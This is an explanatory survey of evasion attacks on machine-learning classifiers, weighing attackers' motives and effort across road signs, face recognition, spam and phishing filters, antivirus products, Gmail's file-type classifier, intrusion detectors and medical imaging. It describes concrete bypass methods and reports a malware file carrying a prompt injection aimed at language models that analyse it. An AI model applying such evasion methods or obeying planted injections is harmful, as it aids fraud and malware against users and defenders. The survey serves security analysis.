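Researchers often justify defences against small changes with the example of a stop sign altered so that a driverless car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants a crash can instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. None of these requires knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign down works in any light and from any distance. Driverless cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs over and some junctions never had one.

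This argument is strong if the saboteur wants any crash at a particular junction, but weaker if they want only one company's cars to fail. Human drivers notice a fallen sign and somebody reports it, whereas a few odd stickers might stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can strengthen an attack. Still, the stickers have to work on a moving car's camera, and the car may have other information about the junction.

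They found similar problems with other popular examples. A driver could design a number plate that traffic cameras misread, but a misreading would probably bring in a human reviewer, who could read the plate. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat the reviewer too. A fraudster could alter a cheque so that a bank's machine reads a larger amount, but the bank would reverse the payment sooner if a teller saw that the amounts didn't match. An ordinary forgery might go undetected for longer. Raff and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, where changing a diagnosis by altering a scan undetected takes considerably more effort than altering the medical record.

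Only some of these alternatives count as evasion. A forged cheque or an altered record bypasses the model, so it does not add to the risk of evasion. The sprayed number plate and the covered sign do count, because they are inputs crafted to make the model fail. So does a malicious program whose author has scrambled its contents with a ready-made "packing" tool, which Raff and colleagues give as an easier alternative to a machine-learning attack. An operator who takes these arguments as proof that nobody will bother with evasion could overlook its easiest forms.

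The easiest route may be to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs and wait for the model to make a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If a detector wrongly accepts 1% of prohibited pictures and its errors are independent, someone who submits 100 different prohibited pictures has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. This suits a troll who wants to get any offensive picture through, but it is less useful to someone who needs one particular picture accepted. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed raised the model's error rate on normal inputs, which makes this attack easier.

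Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with the others about how much weight to give ordinary errors. He argued in the paper that security also depends on how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and reuse it on other models. The fast gradient sign method almost always finds an error in most undefended image classifiers, even though the images it produces would practically never occur by chance. How much ordinary accuracy to give up to harden a model therefore depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a hardened model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

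### Supplier, beneficiary and victim

Judging an evader's motive and opportunity requires distinguishing who supplies the input, who benefits from a wrong answer and who is harmed by it.

| Case | Supplies the input | Benefits from the error | Is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Spammer | Spammer | Recipients |
| Skin photograph for the patient's own treatment | Patient | Nobody | Patient |
| Skin photograph for a compensation claim | Patient | Patient | Insurer |
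| Pirated boxing match | Pirate | Pirate and viewers | Broadcaster |
| Scan altered by an employee with a grudge | Hospital | Employee | Patient and hospital |
| Defaced stop sign | Road authority | Saboteur | Road users |

Risk is highest when the same person supplies the input and benefits from the error. A spammer, for example, needs nobody's help, and the attempt attracts no attention because sending email is normal. If someone else supplies the input, the beneficiary has to bribe or trick that person, or tamper with the input on its way to the model. Each of these takes more effort or money and increases the chance of being caught.

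An insider avoids much of this effort. A hospital employee with a grudge may already be able to open a patient's scan, but can often change the written result too, which is simpler. Raff and colleagues make the same point about white-box attackers in general. Someone who has obtained a company's model and training data probably has easier ways to do harm, so a hardened model is mostly a second line of defence after a break-in. But if the hospital logs every change to its records and not to its images, the insider might prefer to alter the scan because the change is less likely to be noticed.

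A competitor of the company that sells the model may benefit from showing that the model fails. One embarrassing error is enough, and the competitor can choose the input, try as often as the service allows and publish only the best result. People looking for fame or amusement are in the same position. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that users had posted after fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. The successful inputs included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. For these users, having other people find out was part of the gain.

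A saboteur's gain is harder to estimate, since revenge has no market price and the saboteur may accept a loss to harm someone else. The operator can't infer the gain from the harm they would suffer, because a prank done for amusement could cause an accident. The operator usually knows more about the attack's cost, the access it requires and the easier alternatives than about *G*.

The chance of discovery also depends on who is harmed. Recipients of spam can see and report it. An insurer that pays a false claim may never learn of its mistake, and viewers of a pirated boxing match have good reason not to report it. When the victims cannot see the error and the witnesses benefit from it, *r* may stay close to zero unless the operator checks a sample of decisions.

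Evasion can happen even without a deliberate attacker. An advertiser who tests thousands of versions of an email and keeps the ones that sell best will tend to keep the ones that get past spam filters, whether or not anyone was thinking about filters. The advertiser supplies the input and benefits from the error, and finds the evasive versions by selecting for sales.

### A hat that draws attention

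An attack that avoids face recognition can succeed technically and still defeat its own purpose. In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) tried to fool ArcFace, a publicly available face recognition model, with a rectangular paper sticker on a hat. ArcFace scores the similarity between a new photograph and a stored one, and the system recognises the person if the score exceeds a threshold. With full access to the model, they designed a sticker for each wearer by repeatedly following the gradient while varying the sticker's position and bend. The wearers pulled their hats down to their eyes because the attack worked best with the sticker as low as possible.

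Komkov and Petiushko tested the stickers on ten people, photographed from the front in even light. With the sticker on, nine of the ten scored 0.2 or less against their own stored photographs. Komkov and Petiushko gave no success rate because operators choose different thresholds, but the thresholds they mention range from 0.328 to 0.823, so all nine would have gone unrecognised. The score fell by more than 0.5 for everyone except two children under ten, whose scores were already lower without the sticker.

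Raff and colleagues object that a conspicuous sticker signals that the wearer is trying to hide, and may attract more scrutiny than going without it. In the payoff formula, the sticker raises *q* and may also raise *r*. Raff and colleagues also point out that the attack was much less effective on other recognition models. Neither paper tested how guards respond to the hat, so it is unknown how much extra scrutiny it attracts. The objection is much weaker at a camera that nobody watches, but a scarf or a mask might work just as well there. The hat is most useful where guards would stop someone with a covered face but ignore a coloured rectangle on the forehead.

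It also helps only people who gain from being missed. Someone on a list of banned visitors wants the system to find no match, but an intruder at a locked door needs it to match them to an authorised person. Gilmer and colleagues thought an intruder at a guarded entrance would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which could fool the guard too, to patterned glasses that fool only the software.

### Evaders with a defensible aim

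The payoff formula does not account for whether the evader deserves to succeed. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) points out that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. It also describes photographers who might alter their protest pictures before publishing them, so that software cannot automatically identify the people shown. In such cases the classifier's operator may be the one threatening someone's rights.

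Hardening a model can do harm. Albert and colleagues imagine a repressive state that trains its cameras to recognize people wearing masks. Protesters switch to specially patterned clothes and glasses, and the state responds by identifying them from their irises or the way they walk. Each improvement in security leaves the protesters under closer surveillance. Albert and colleagues want suppliers to refuse to harden systems where human rights are at risk, though they concede that voluntary rules have done little to stop abuses of commercial spyware. A supplier can't harden a model against criminals without also hardening it against protesters, so it has to decide whether to refuse based on who the customer is and how they will use the model.

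Researchers may overlook this problem because of how they think about attackers. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the broader impact statements that researchers in the field wrote for their papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of these researchers assumed that attackers are bad and defenders are good, and that making systems robust is desirable whatever their use.

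Censorship is a current example. A censor at an internet provider cannot read encrypted traffic, but a classifier can guess which application a connection belongs to from the sizes and timing of its first packets (the small units in which data travels). *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studied how well software could disguise a blocked application as an allowed one by adding padding and delays. When the software knew the whole opening sequence in advance, the disguise worked about 82% of the time on each of two datasets. When it had to alter each packet before seeing the next, as it would on a live connection, the disguise worked 33.2% of the time on one dataset and 5.6% on the other.

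Only the lower figures belong in the payoff formula, and they come from recorded traffic and trained classifiers, so success against a working censor could differ. Once someone has written the software, using it takes little effort. Users may gain access to news available nowhere else, but they could go to prison if caught. That risk may deter someone from even an easy attempt, however good their reason for making it.

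### Research without a realistic attacker

A common reply to the criticism of imperceptible changes is that they are worth studying even if no attacker needs them. According to Carlini, one early line of work on adversarial examples was entirely about generalisation, meaning how well a model handles inputs unlike those it learned from, while a parallel line considered security. If a change that nobody can see makes a model label a panda as a gibbon, the model must be relying on something other than what people see in the picture. Raff and colleagues doubt that most companies need the defences this research produces, but they defend the research as a way to find out what models learn and why.

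Gilmer and colleagues largely accept this. They advise researchers to either start from a realistic threat or present their work as a contribution to machine learning in general. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* gives a less flattering explanation, which is that the topic is popular because one short equation defines the problem, researchers need no knowledge of any particular application, and the results are fun to read about. That is a guess about motives, and it doesn't affect whether the results are informative.

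The scientific defence is weaker when a paper claims that resisting small changes makes a product safer. Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the small-change limit as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on a hardened model for reading handwritten digits, which no one had broken within its stated limit of 0.3 per pixel. When they ignored the limit and changed only the background of each image, leaving the digit readable, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, typically after six attempts, and required no knowledge of how it worked.

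The research has had practical results for attackers, however. Komkov and Petiushko designed their hat sticker with a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method, which came from work on small changes to digital images. A technique can therefore be useful beyond the artificial problem it was developed for, and Goodfellow makes a similar case for studying small changes as basic research. Carlini would still rather see more work on real systems, where an attacker may get few queries and know nothing about how the system processes an image. Such conditions expose limits in existing tools that a standard laboratory test would miss.

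A test is most useful to an operator when it matches what an evader would try. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a claimant could get a false diagnosis by using red make-up. It would learn little from a supplier's figure for robust accuracy against pixel changes of up to 8/255, and more from asking a few employees to fake a rash.

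## Spam, malware and fraud filters, where evasion is routine

Evasion is an everyday problem for operators of spam, malware and fraud filters, because the people sending the spam, malicious software or fraudulent claims write the input themselves and profit when a filter misclassifies it. They can usually try again easily, and they often find out whether an attempt got through.

Even a small improvement in evasion can be worth a lot to the sender. In an invented example, a spammer pays $200 to send 10 million advertisements, and a filter stops 99.5% of them. Of the 50,000 that arrive, one in 5,000 leads to a $40 sale, so the spammer earns $400, a profit of $200. If better wording gets 1% through instead of 0.5%, sales double and the profit triples to $600. The extra $400 could justify an afternoon of rewording, even though a change of half a percentage point would hardly show in a test of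 the filter's accuracy.

Some evaders learn the result faster than others. A spammer can open an email account that the filter protects and check the inbox, as in Lowd and Meek's experiments. A malware author can install an antivirus product at home and scan every version before releasing one. Someone running a phishing page, which imitates a real website to collect passwords, may have to wait to see whether the page appears on a blocklist. A card fraudster knows within seconds whether a payment went through, but a failed attempt may make the stolen card unusable.

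### Four layers at Facebook

Experiments on evasion often assume that a single classifier reads the content and returns its verdict to the sender. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, compared this picture with three cases from practice. The first is Facebook's defence against spam, which one of them knew from working at its parent company, Meta. A spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link has to get past four layers:

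- Automation: is a script or bot making the request?
- Access: did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake, hijacked or using a stolen access token?
- Activity: does the account behave like a spammer, for example in how fast it acts and whom it contacts?
- Application: does the content itself break a rule, such as the ban on nudity?

The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the last layer of defense. If the earlier layers work well, most violations that reach it are small in scale and come from ordinary users.

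This arrangement makes a query attack difficult. The first layer stops rapid, repeated submissions, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them. Facebook may ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA, or wait before acting, and the same post can get different responses at different times. The layers also share information, so an account flagged as slightly suspicious by the fake-account detector may be allowed to post less often.

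If each of the four layers independently stopped 80% of attempts, one attempt in 625 would succeed. Real layers are unlikely to be independent, because a spammer who has hijacked a long-established account may get past several of them. Apruzzese and colleagues give no figures for how much spam gets through all four. Still, a laboratory success rate against one image classifier is a poor guide to a spammer's chance of success on Facebook.

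### What phishers did to their pages

For their second case, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples made by real attackers. They found almost nothing in a public database of AI incidents, so they turned to the logs of a security company's phishing detector. The detector combines several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare a page with the genuine one, and look for forms where a visitor could type a password. It gives each page a score, and analysts review the pages whose scores are inconclusive.

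In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, and 9,174 of them needed review. Two of the researchers checked screenshots of these pages until they had found 100 possible adversarial examples, which took about 4,600 pages. On the other 98% or so, the detector had made ordinary errors because the pages differed from its training data, for example by showing a new logo.

The 100 suspicious pages contained these tricks, often more than one to a page:

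| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlapping or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Blurring, cropping, stretching or masking the logo on a phishing page causes text-recognition software to misread the company's name, while visitors still recognise it. Phishers have used such tricks for decades. Removing the logo is even simpler, but it probably makes the page less convincing to its intended victims.

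Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the tricks were easy to carry out, effective and unlikely to have come from gradient calculations, though they acknowledged that they couldn't be certain without asking the attackers. Their method also made gradient attacks easy to miss. They judged screenshots by eye, which would not reveal faint changes to pixels, and saw only pages that had left the detector unsure. A strong attack might have made the detector confident that a page was legitimate, and such a page would never have reached the analysts.

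The evidence that simple tricks work is therefore stronger than the evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, an entry in PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI, appears to describe the same case. It lists the case as one in which adversarial examples turned up in the logs. That is accurate if "adversarial examples" covers any altered input that misleads a model, but readers could easily take it as proof that phishers use gradient attacks.

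Apruzzese and colleagues quote an exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained why such attacks may be unattractive. In his view, finding an adversarial example takes less effort than building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them. He also asked "why prioritize this one?" when many more common attacks already get past detectors.

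Researchers have given these filters little attention, even though attackers target them daily. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

### Counting queries and counting days

The third case is a 2021 contest in which participants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. They could change a page's code as long as the page looked the same in a browser. A detector counted as evaded if it gave the page a phishing probability below 0.1. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, the organisers' account, each evasion earned one point, and ties went to the team that had used fewer queries. Submitting a full solution took 70 queries, one for each combination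 of page and detector.

Four teams scored all 70 points, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners used the fewest queries, which is how research usually measures the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at when the teams submitted their work. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, finished on day 42, the last day of the contest. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12.

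The winners may therefore have spent up to 84 person-days, compared with the other entrant's 12. This overstates the difference because the winners waited to see how others were doing. They had first planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred. Instead, they relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work.

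The team that used 9,982 queries probably automated its search and put in little human effort. A criminal who can test pages freely might prefer that approach, since using few queries earns a prize only in a contest. However, it would probably fail against Facebook's first layer. The contest also gave participants an exact score after every attempt, which phishers seldom get. To see the commercial detector's verdict in the second case, an attacker has to subscribe to the security company's product, open the phishing page and wait for the page to be added to a blocklist.

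### Proofpoint's scores in email headers

Researchers at Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint's commercial email filter exposed its scores. The filter wrote details of its spam analysis into each message's header, the technical information that email programs normally hide. A sender could obtain these details without an account protected by the filter, by writing to an address that didn't exist. If the customer's mail server returned the message, the returned copy could include the header.

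With enough messages and their scores, the researchers could train a surrogate model and find out which words improved a message's score. They then used this to get emails past the live filter, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*. The attack combined the good-word method with a transfer attack. The scores made the surrogate much easier to train than verdicts alone would have. The flaw affected versions of Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019, according to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database.

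In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint played down the danger, rating its severity 3.7, or "low", on the standard scale of 0 to 10. It said that the copied score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the engine concerned did not screen for malware. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers had a second engine that adjusted its scores in real time for each recipient.

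Proofpoint's arguments are reasonable, but the company gave no measurements to support them. Updating the rules every five minutes helps only if the updates change the weights of the words that the evader has found. The second engine could protect only the customers who used it.

Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses before it reached a server that would return it to the sender. Customers could also leave the scores out of the headers, which the company said would not affect filtering. Both measures cut off the evader's feedback without changing the classifier. PromptRiskDB lists the case as an exercise, and Proofpoint's response mentions no criminal use. Anyone who had already collected enough scores could have kept the surrogate model, though it would have become less accurate as the filter changed.

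### Cylance and the video game

In 2019 researchers at the Australian security company Skylight Cyber, who said they were not experts in AI, found a way to make Cylance's antivirus product accept most malicious programs. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes their method.

The product's detailed log showed a score for each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. A slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852. The researchers reverse-engineered the software and found the function that calculated the score. They wrote a small program that called this function directly, which let them test files as often as they liked on their own computer.

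The product described each file with 7,000 features. Many would have been hard to change without breaking the program, but others depended only on the strings, or pieces of text, in the file. The researchers also found a list of exceptions for particular families of legitimate software, including an online game. They guessed that Cylance had retrained its model to accept the game and that the model now gave too much weight to the game's strings. They bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of strings and added them to the end of the Mimikatz file. The file's score rose to 999, and the tool still worked.

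The researchers later cut the added text to 60 kilobytes by keeping only strings that the model used. This is another good-word attack, with strings from a game instead of words from ordinary email. They had full access to the model and could have tried a gradient attack, but they needed only a sensible guess and one command.

Reported success rates differ. Skylight Cyber reported 100% for the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% for a larger sample of 384, while SecurityWeek reported over 83% for the same larger sample. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, reports that Cylance's own tests found 50%. Even a 50% success rate is alarming, because an unskilled attacker could apply the method to malware written by someone else.

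Loeb (2019) reported in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July without first telling Cylance. Skylight initially withheld the game's name. On 21 July, Cylance sent out an automatic patch that checked files for tampering, made the model detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

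Cylance then said it had fully fixed the flaw. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the method still worked on the home edition and that it could not check the business edition. The same day, it named the game, Rocket League, and published the list of strings. Neither Skylight Cyber nor the CERT Coordination Center reported any criminal use of the method. The centre expected the patch to stop the known strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It recommended keeping signatures and hand-written rules alongside the model.

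### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

Attackers could target one classifier in Gmail's malware detection without having to fool the main malware scanners. Scanning every attachment thoroughly would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first checks for signatures of known malware. A classifier called Magika then helps identify the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malware in PDFs.

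Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested this weakness with Google's permission. Google had published the version of Magika that Gmail was using, so the researchers could run a white-box attack on their own computers. They used gradients to find the most influential bytes, tried different values for them, and kept the change that helped most. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end, so the search was small even for a file of several megabytes.

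In the first test, the altered files did not have to open afterward. Changing five bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time on 1,130 files of 113 types. The second test allowed only changes that left a file working, such as edits to comments in a PDF or to file names in a ZIP archive. Changing 13 bytes then succeeded 90% of the time across seven common formats, and more changes raised the success rate to 100%.

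They also tried the attack on Gmail itself. The website refused any file whose name ended in ".exe", and a name ending in ".pdf" appeared to send the file to the PDF scanner however Magika classified it. They therefore removed the ending from the name of a malicious PDF and altered the file to fool Magika and the simpler file-type checks. Gmail delivered the file when they sent it to a second account of their own.

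Removing the ending gets the file past Gmail but makes the recipient less likely to open it. The file still opened as a PDF on one version of the Linux system Ubuntu, but on other computers the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the ending. Because of the steps needed to reach Magika, the 90% success rate against the model is not the rate at which malware would have reached and infected users.

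Retraining Magika from a different random start and keeping the new version private gave only limited protection. An evader who trained one surrogate model and changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time, and training more surrogates raised the rate considerably. Hardening the model against changes of 15 bytes reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%.

The defence Google finally adopted scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. Nasr and colleagues borrowed the scrambling step from AES, a standard encryption method, but applied only one round of it because more rounds made the model noticeably less accurate. The production model was trained on scrambled files, so an attacker without the key cannot easily build a similar surrogate model.

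| Evader's position | Bytes changed | Success against Magika |
|---|---|---|
| Has the exact model, file may break | 5 | 90% |
| Has the exact model, file must still work | 13 | 90% |
| Has one surrogate, target retrained privately | 10 | 35% |
| Has 512 surrogates, target scrambles its input | 50 | 20% |

The last figure is a large improvement, but a malware author is not limited to 50 bytes. Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes near the start of the file, and nobody reads those bytes. With enough changes, even random ones sometimes fooled the defended model. Someone who obtained the secret key could also attack the model directly.

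Nasr and colleagues present Magika as a case where a gradient attack is easier than the usual alternative of disguising the malware itself from a specialised scanner. That is plausible because Google had published the exact model and the attack could reuse existing methods. They report no criminal use of the attack, and Google has since deployed the new defence.

### Faked faces in a tax fraud

In a case reported in 2021, criminals took about $77 million by defeating the face verification of a Chinese tax system. They needed the system to accept them as someone else, and they used faked faces instead of small changes to an image.

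Hardening the model against faint pixel changes would have been little help, because the faked face was supposed to look like the real person. A system that found a match had technically compared the two faces correctly, but it also needed to establish that a live person was present. The possible gain was large enough to pay for a great deal of preparation, whereas a spammer has to keep the cost of each message far below a cent. An operator estimating the threat from fraud should therefore start with what an attacker would gain from a successful deception.

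### Why intrusion detectors are harder to evade

A network intrusion detection system monitors an organisation's network traffic and warns staff about signs of an attack. Intruders have an obvious reason to evade it, but elShehaby and Matrawy argue in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026, first version 2023) that precisely calculated attacks are seldom feasible.

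Their first reason is the lack of feedback. The detector reports to the organisation's staff, so an intruder sees neither its score nor its verdict and can't run a query attack. The intruder might train a surrogate on similar traffic, but would struggle to check whether an input that fools the surrogate also fools the real detector.

The intruder also can't set each of the model's inputs separately, because the detector usually works on features calculated from a connection, such as the size of the largest packet. Suppose a connection has ten packets with an average size of 500 bytes, and the largest is 900 bytes. If the intruder pads that packet to 1,400 bytes, the total rises from 5,000 to 5,500 bytes and the average rises to 550. A gradient attack might require a larger maximum and a smaller average, but this padding increases both. The altered traffic must also still accomplish what the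 intruder intended, and the changes must survive any further processing before the features reach the model.

Finally, the model may change before the intruder can use what they have learned about it. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments, regular retraining on recent traffic made gradient attacks less effective, even though the training data contained no such attacks.

In a later paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested how much the detector's design matters. They compared about 2,200 configurations and gave the evader full knowledge of the model and direct control of its features. A small network with 30 features kept the evader's success rate below 30% when each feature could change by half a standard deviation. The success rate was above 50% against some larger networks with more features, even after hardening.

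The small network's advantage may be smaller than it appears. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute some of it to the network's activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output), which often leaves the attack with no gradient to follow. An evader who searched without gradients might still find the network's errors. They tested only gradient attacks, which they consider impractical against real intrusion detectors.

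Cruder methods of evasion can still work. The same paper describes blind changes to traffic as the most practical attack, because they require no knowledge of the model and are very easy to make. But their results are inconsistent, as they were when Wu and colleagues disguised live connections. In its 2019 notice on Cylance, however, the CERT Coordination Center mentioned some evidence that network traffic classifiers remained relatively easy to deceive.

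Evasion that works only some of the time is a bigger problem for an intruder than for a spammer. A spammer who fails 99 times in 100 can still make money because each failed message costs almost nothing, while an intruder who triggers a single alarm may lose access to a network that took months to enter. The difference is smaller where staff ignore most alarms because too many are false, since the intruder can then fail more often without losing access.

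### When a language model writes the message

Language models may make evasion cheaper for people who send spam and phishing emails. Filters can catch a bulk mailing by looking for wording that many messages share, but a language model can write each copy differently and without spelling mistakes. Berlin thought the expensive part of an attack was producing many versions with no common mark, and a language model could do much of that work for text. A spammer could also ask for hundreds of versions of an advertisement, send a few copies of each, and keep using the ones that arrive.

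New wording changes only part of what the filter examines. It doesn't give the spammer a trustworthy sending address, a long-established account or a link that no blocklist contains. On Facebook, a spammer with perfect text would still have to get past the checks on automation, access and activity. A filter that relies mainly on wording is probably more vulnerable to spam written with language models than one that also checks the sender.

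Attackers may gain more by exploiting a trusted sender's reputation than by improving their text. The security company Guardio investigated a campaign whose phishing emails came from Google itself, a sender Gmail had good reason to trust. The emails used an old threat, telling owners of Facebook business accounts that they had broken a rule and would permanently lose the account unless they replied within 24 hours. Guardio counted roughly 30,000 victims.

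Malware authors have also begun to target language models that analyse their programs. Check Point Research described a malicious file containing a prompt injection aimed at any language model that examined it. An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded the file in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware. One upload is not enough to tell how common the practice is, and the author may only have been experimenting. But adding a few sentences to a program takes almost no effort, so an operator who lets a language model decide whether files are safe should expect more attempts.

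## Medical image classification, where the motive depends on who supplies the image

Patients who want treatment have no reason to fool a classifier that reads their scans. But several people handle each image between the scanner and the insurer that pays for treatment, and some of them could profit from a wrong classification.

### From the camera to the insurer

A clinic might photograph a patient's mole, store the picture and have a classifier score it for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A doctor uses the picture and the score to decide whether to operate. The clinic then bills the insurer, which may ask to see the picture. Hospitals handle X-rays and body scans similarly, but the files travel through a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a network that connects the scanners, a central server and the radiologists' workstations.

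| Step | Who could alter the image | Who might gain from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the picture | Clinic staff, or a patient at home | A clinic that earns a fee per procedure, or a claimant |
| Storing and sending it | Hospital staff, an intruder, or a patient who carries the files on a disc | A claimant, a blackmailer, or someone who wants to harm the patient |
| Running the classifier | Whoever operates the software | The clinic, insurer or drug company that operates it |
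| Submitting a claim or trial result | The clinic, the claimant or the company running the trial | The same people |
| Reviewing the claim | The insurer | The insurer |

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) sets out the main financial motives in the United States, which spent around $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016. It cites a study estimating that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011.

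A doctor who earns a fee for each procedure gains from false positives. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer might try to prevent such fraud by paying for surgery only if a classifier detects a condition in the picture that requires it. A dishonest dermatologist could then alter each picture until the classifier returned a positive result.

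An insurer gains from false negatives. If official guidelines obliged it to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirmed diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes), it could alter the mildest positive images so that they were classified as negative, and pay for fewer operations. If regulators let a classifier measure tumours, a drug company might alter scans to make a useless cancer drug look effective. One study put the median revenue of a cancer drug at $1.67 billion four years after approval, so a company could afford to spend heavily on preparing an attack.

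Finlayson and colleagues call these examples hypothetical, and each depends on a rule that lets a classifier's output decide the outcome. The insurer's motive seems the weakest, because an insurer can dispute claims openly, and tampering with patients' images would require its staff to keep quiet. The dermatologist's motive is more plausible, because the dermatologist takes the picture, submits it and receives the money.

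The dermatologist may not have to edit a file. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an eye doctor could fix a patterned patch to the camera lens so that a classifier would label every retina as diseased. The original image would already be misleading, so comparing the submitted file with the stored one would not reveal the tampering.

### Eye, chest and skin images in 2018

To test whether such attacks were feasible, Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on leading systems of the time. One was trained to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They adapted all three from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained to classify everyday photographs.

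They attacked each classifier in two ways. Projected gradient descent spread faint changes over the whole image in 20 steps. The second attack added a visible patch, optimised to work on any image at varying positions and angles. In the black-box versions, they prepared the attack on a separately trained network with the same architecture. As a control, they tried a patch made from a real medical image that the model had confidently placed in the category they wanted.

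| Attack | Correct on retina images | Correct on chest X-rays | Correct on skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Optimised patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The black-box conditions favored the evader. Finlayson and colleagues defended the shared architecture by arguing that most successful medical classifiers came from the same few networks and that developers would probably publish their designs. But Richards and colleagues later found that attacks often transfer less well when the surrogate and the target have different training data. A company may have trained its product on scans that no outsider can obtain.

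Medical images are easier to attack in one respect. Clinics take them from standard positions with standard exposure, so an attack on a retina photograph doesn't have to work under the changes in light and angle that affect a sticker on a road sign.

The patches are a threat mainly where nobody looks at the image. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration announced its first approval of imaging software that could make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. Finlayson and colleagues took this as a sign that such settings would become more common.

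### Newer classifiers and vision-language models

Newer medical classifiers are still easy to fool in the laboratory. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports tests on five sets of images using AutoAttack, with changes to the image limited to 4/255. Some models relied on nonrobust features, patterns that help classify ordinary images but can be reversed by tiny changes. Their balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across categories, fell to 0% on every set. Hardened models scored between 57% and 74% under attack, compared with 73% to 84% on unaltered images.

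*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to avoid the telltale noise that gradient attacks can leave on an X-ray. An image generator redraws the X-ray, guided by a short text prompt. The evader adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The attack is white-box because the adjustments depend on the classifier's gradients.

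They measured the damage by the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than one without it. This chance is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. For three classifiers that detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it was between 0.68 and 0.79 on the original X-rays and between 0.39 and 0.56 on the altered ones. For three that detect 15 diseases at once, it fell from about 0.8 to between 0.44 and 0.49.

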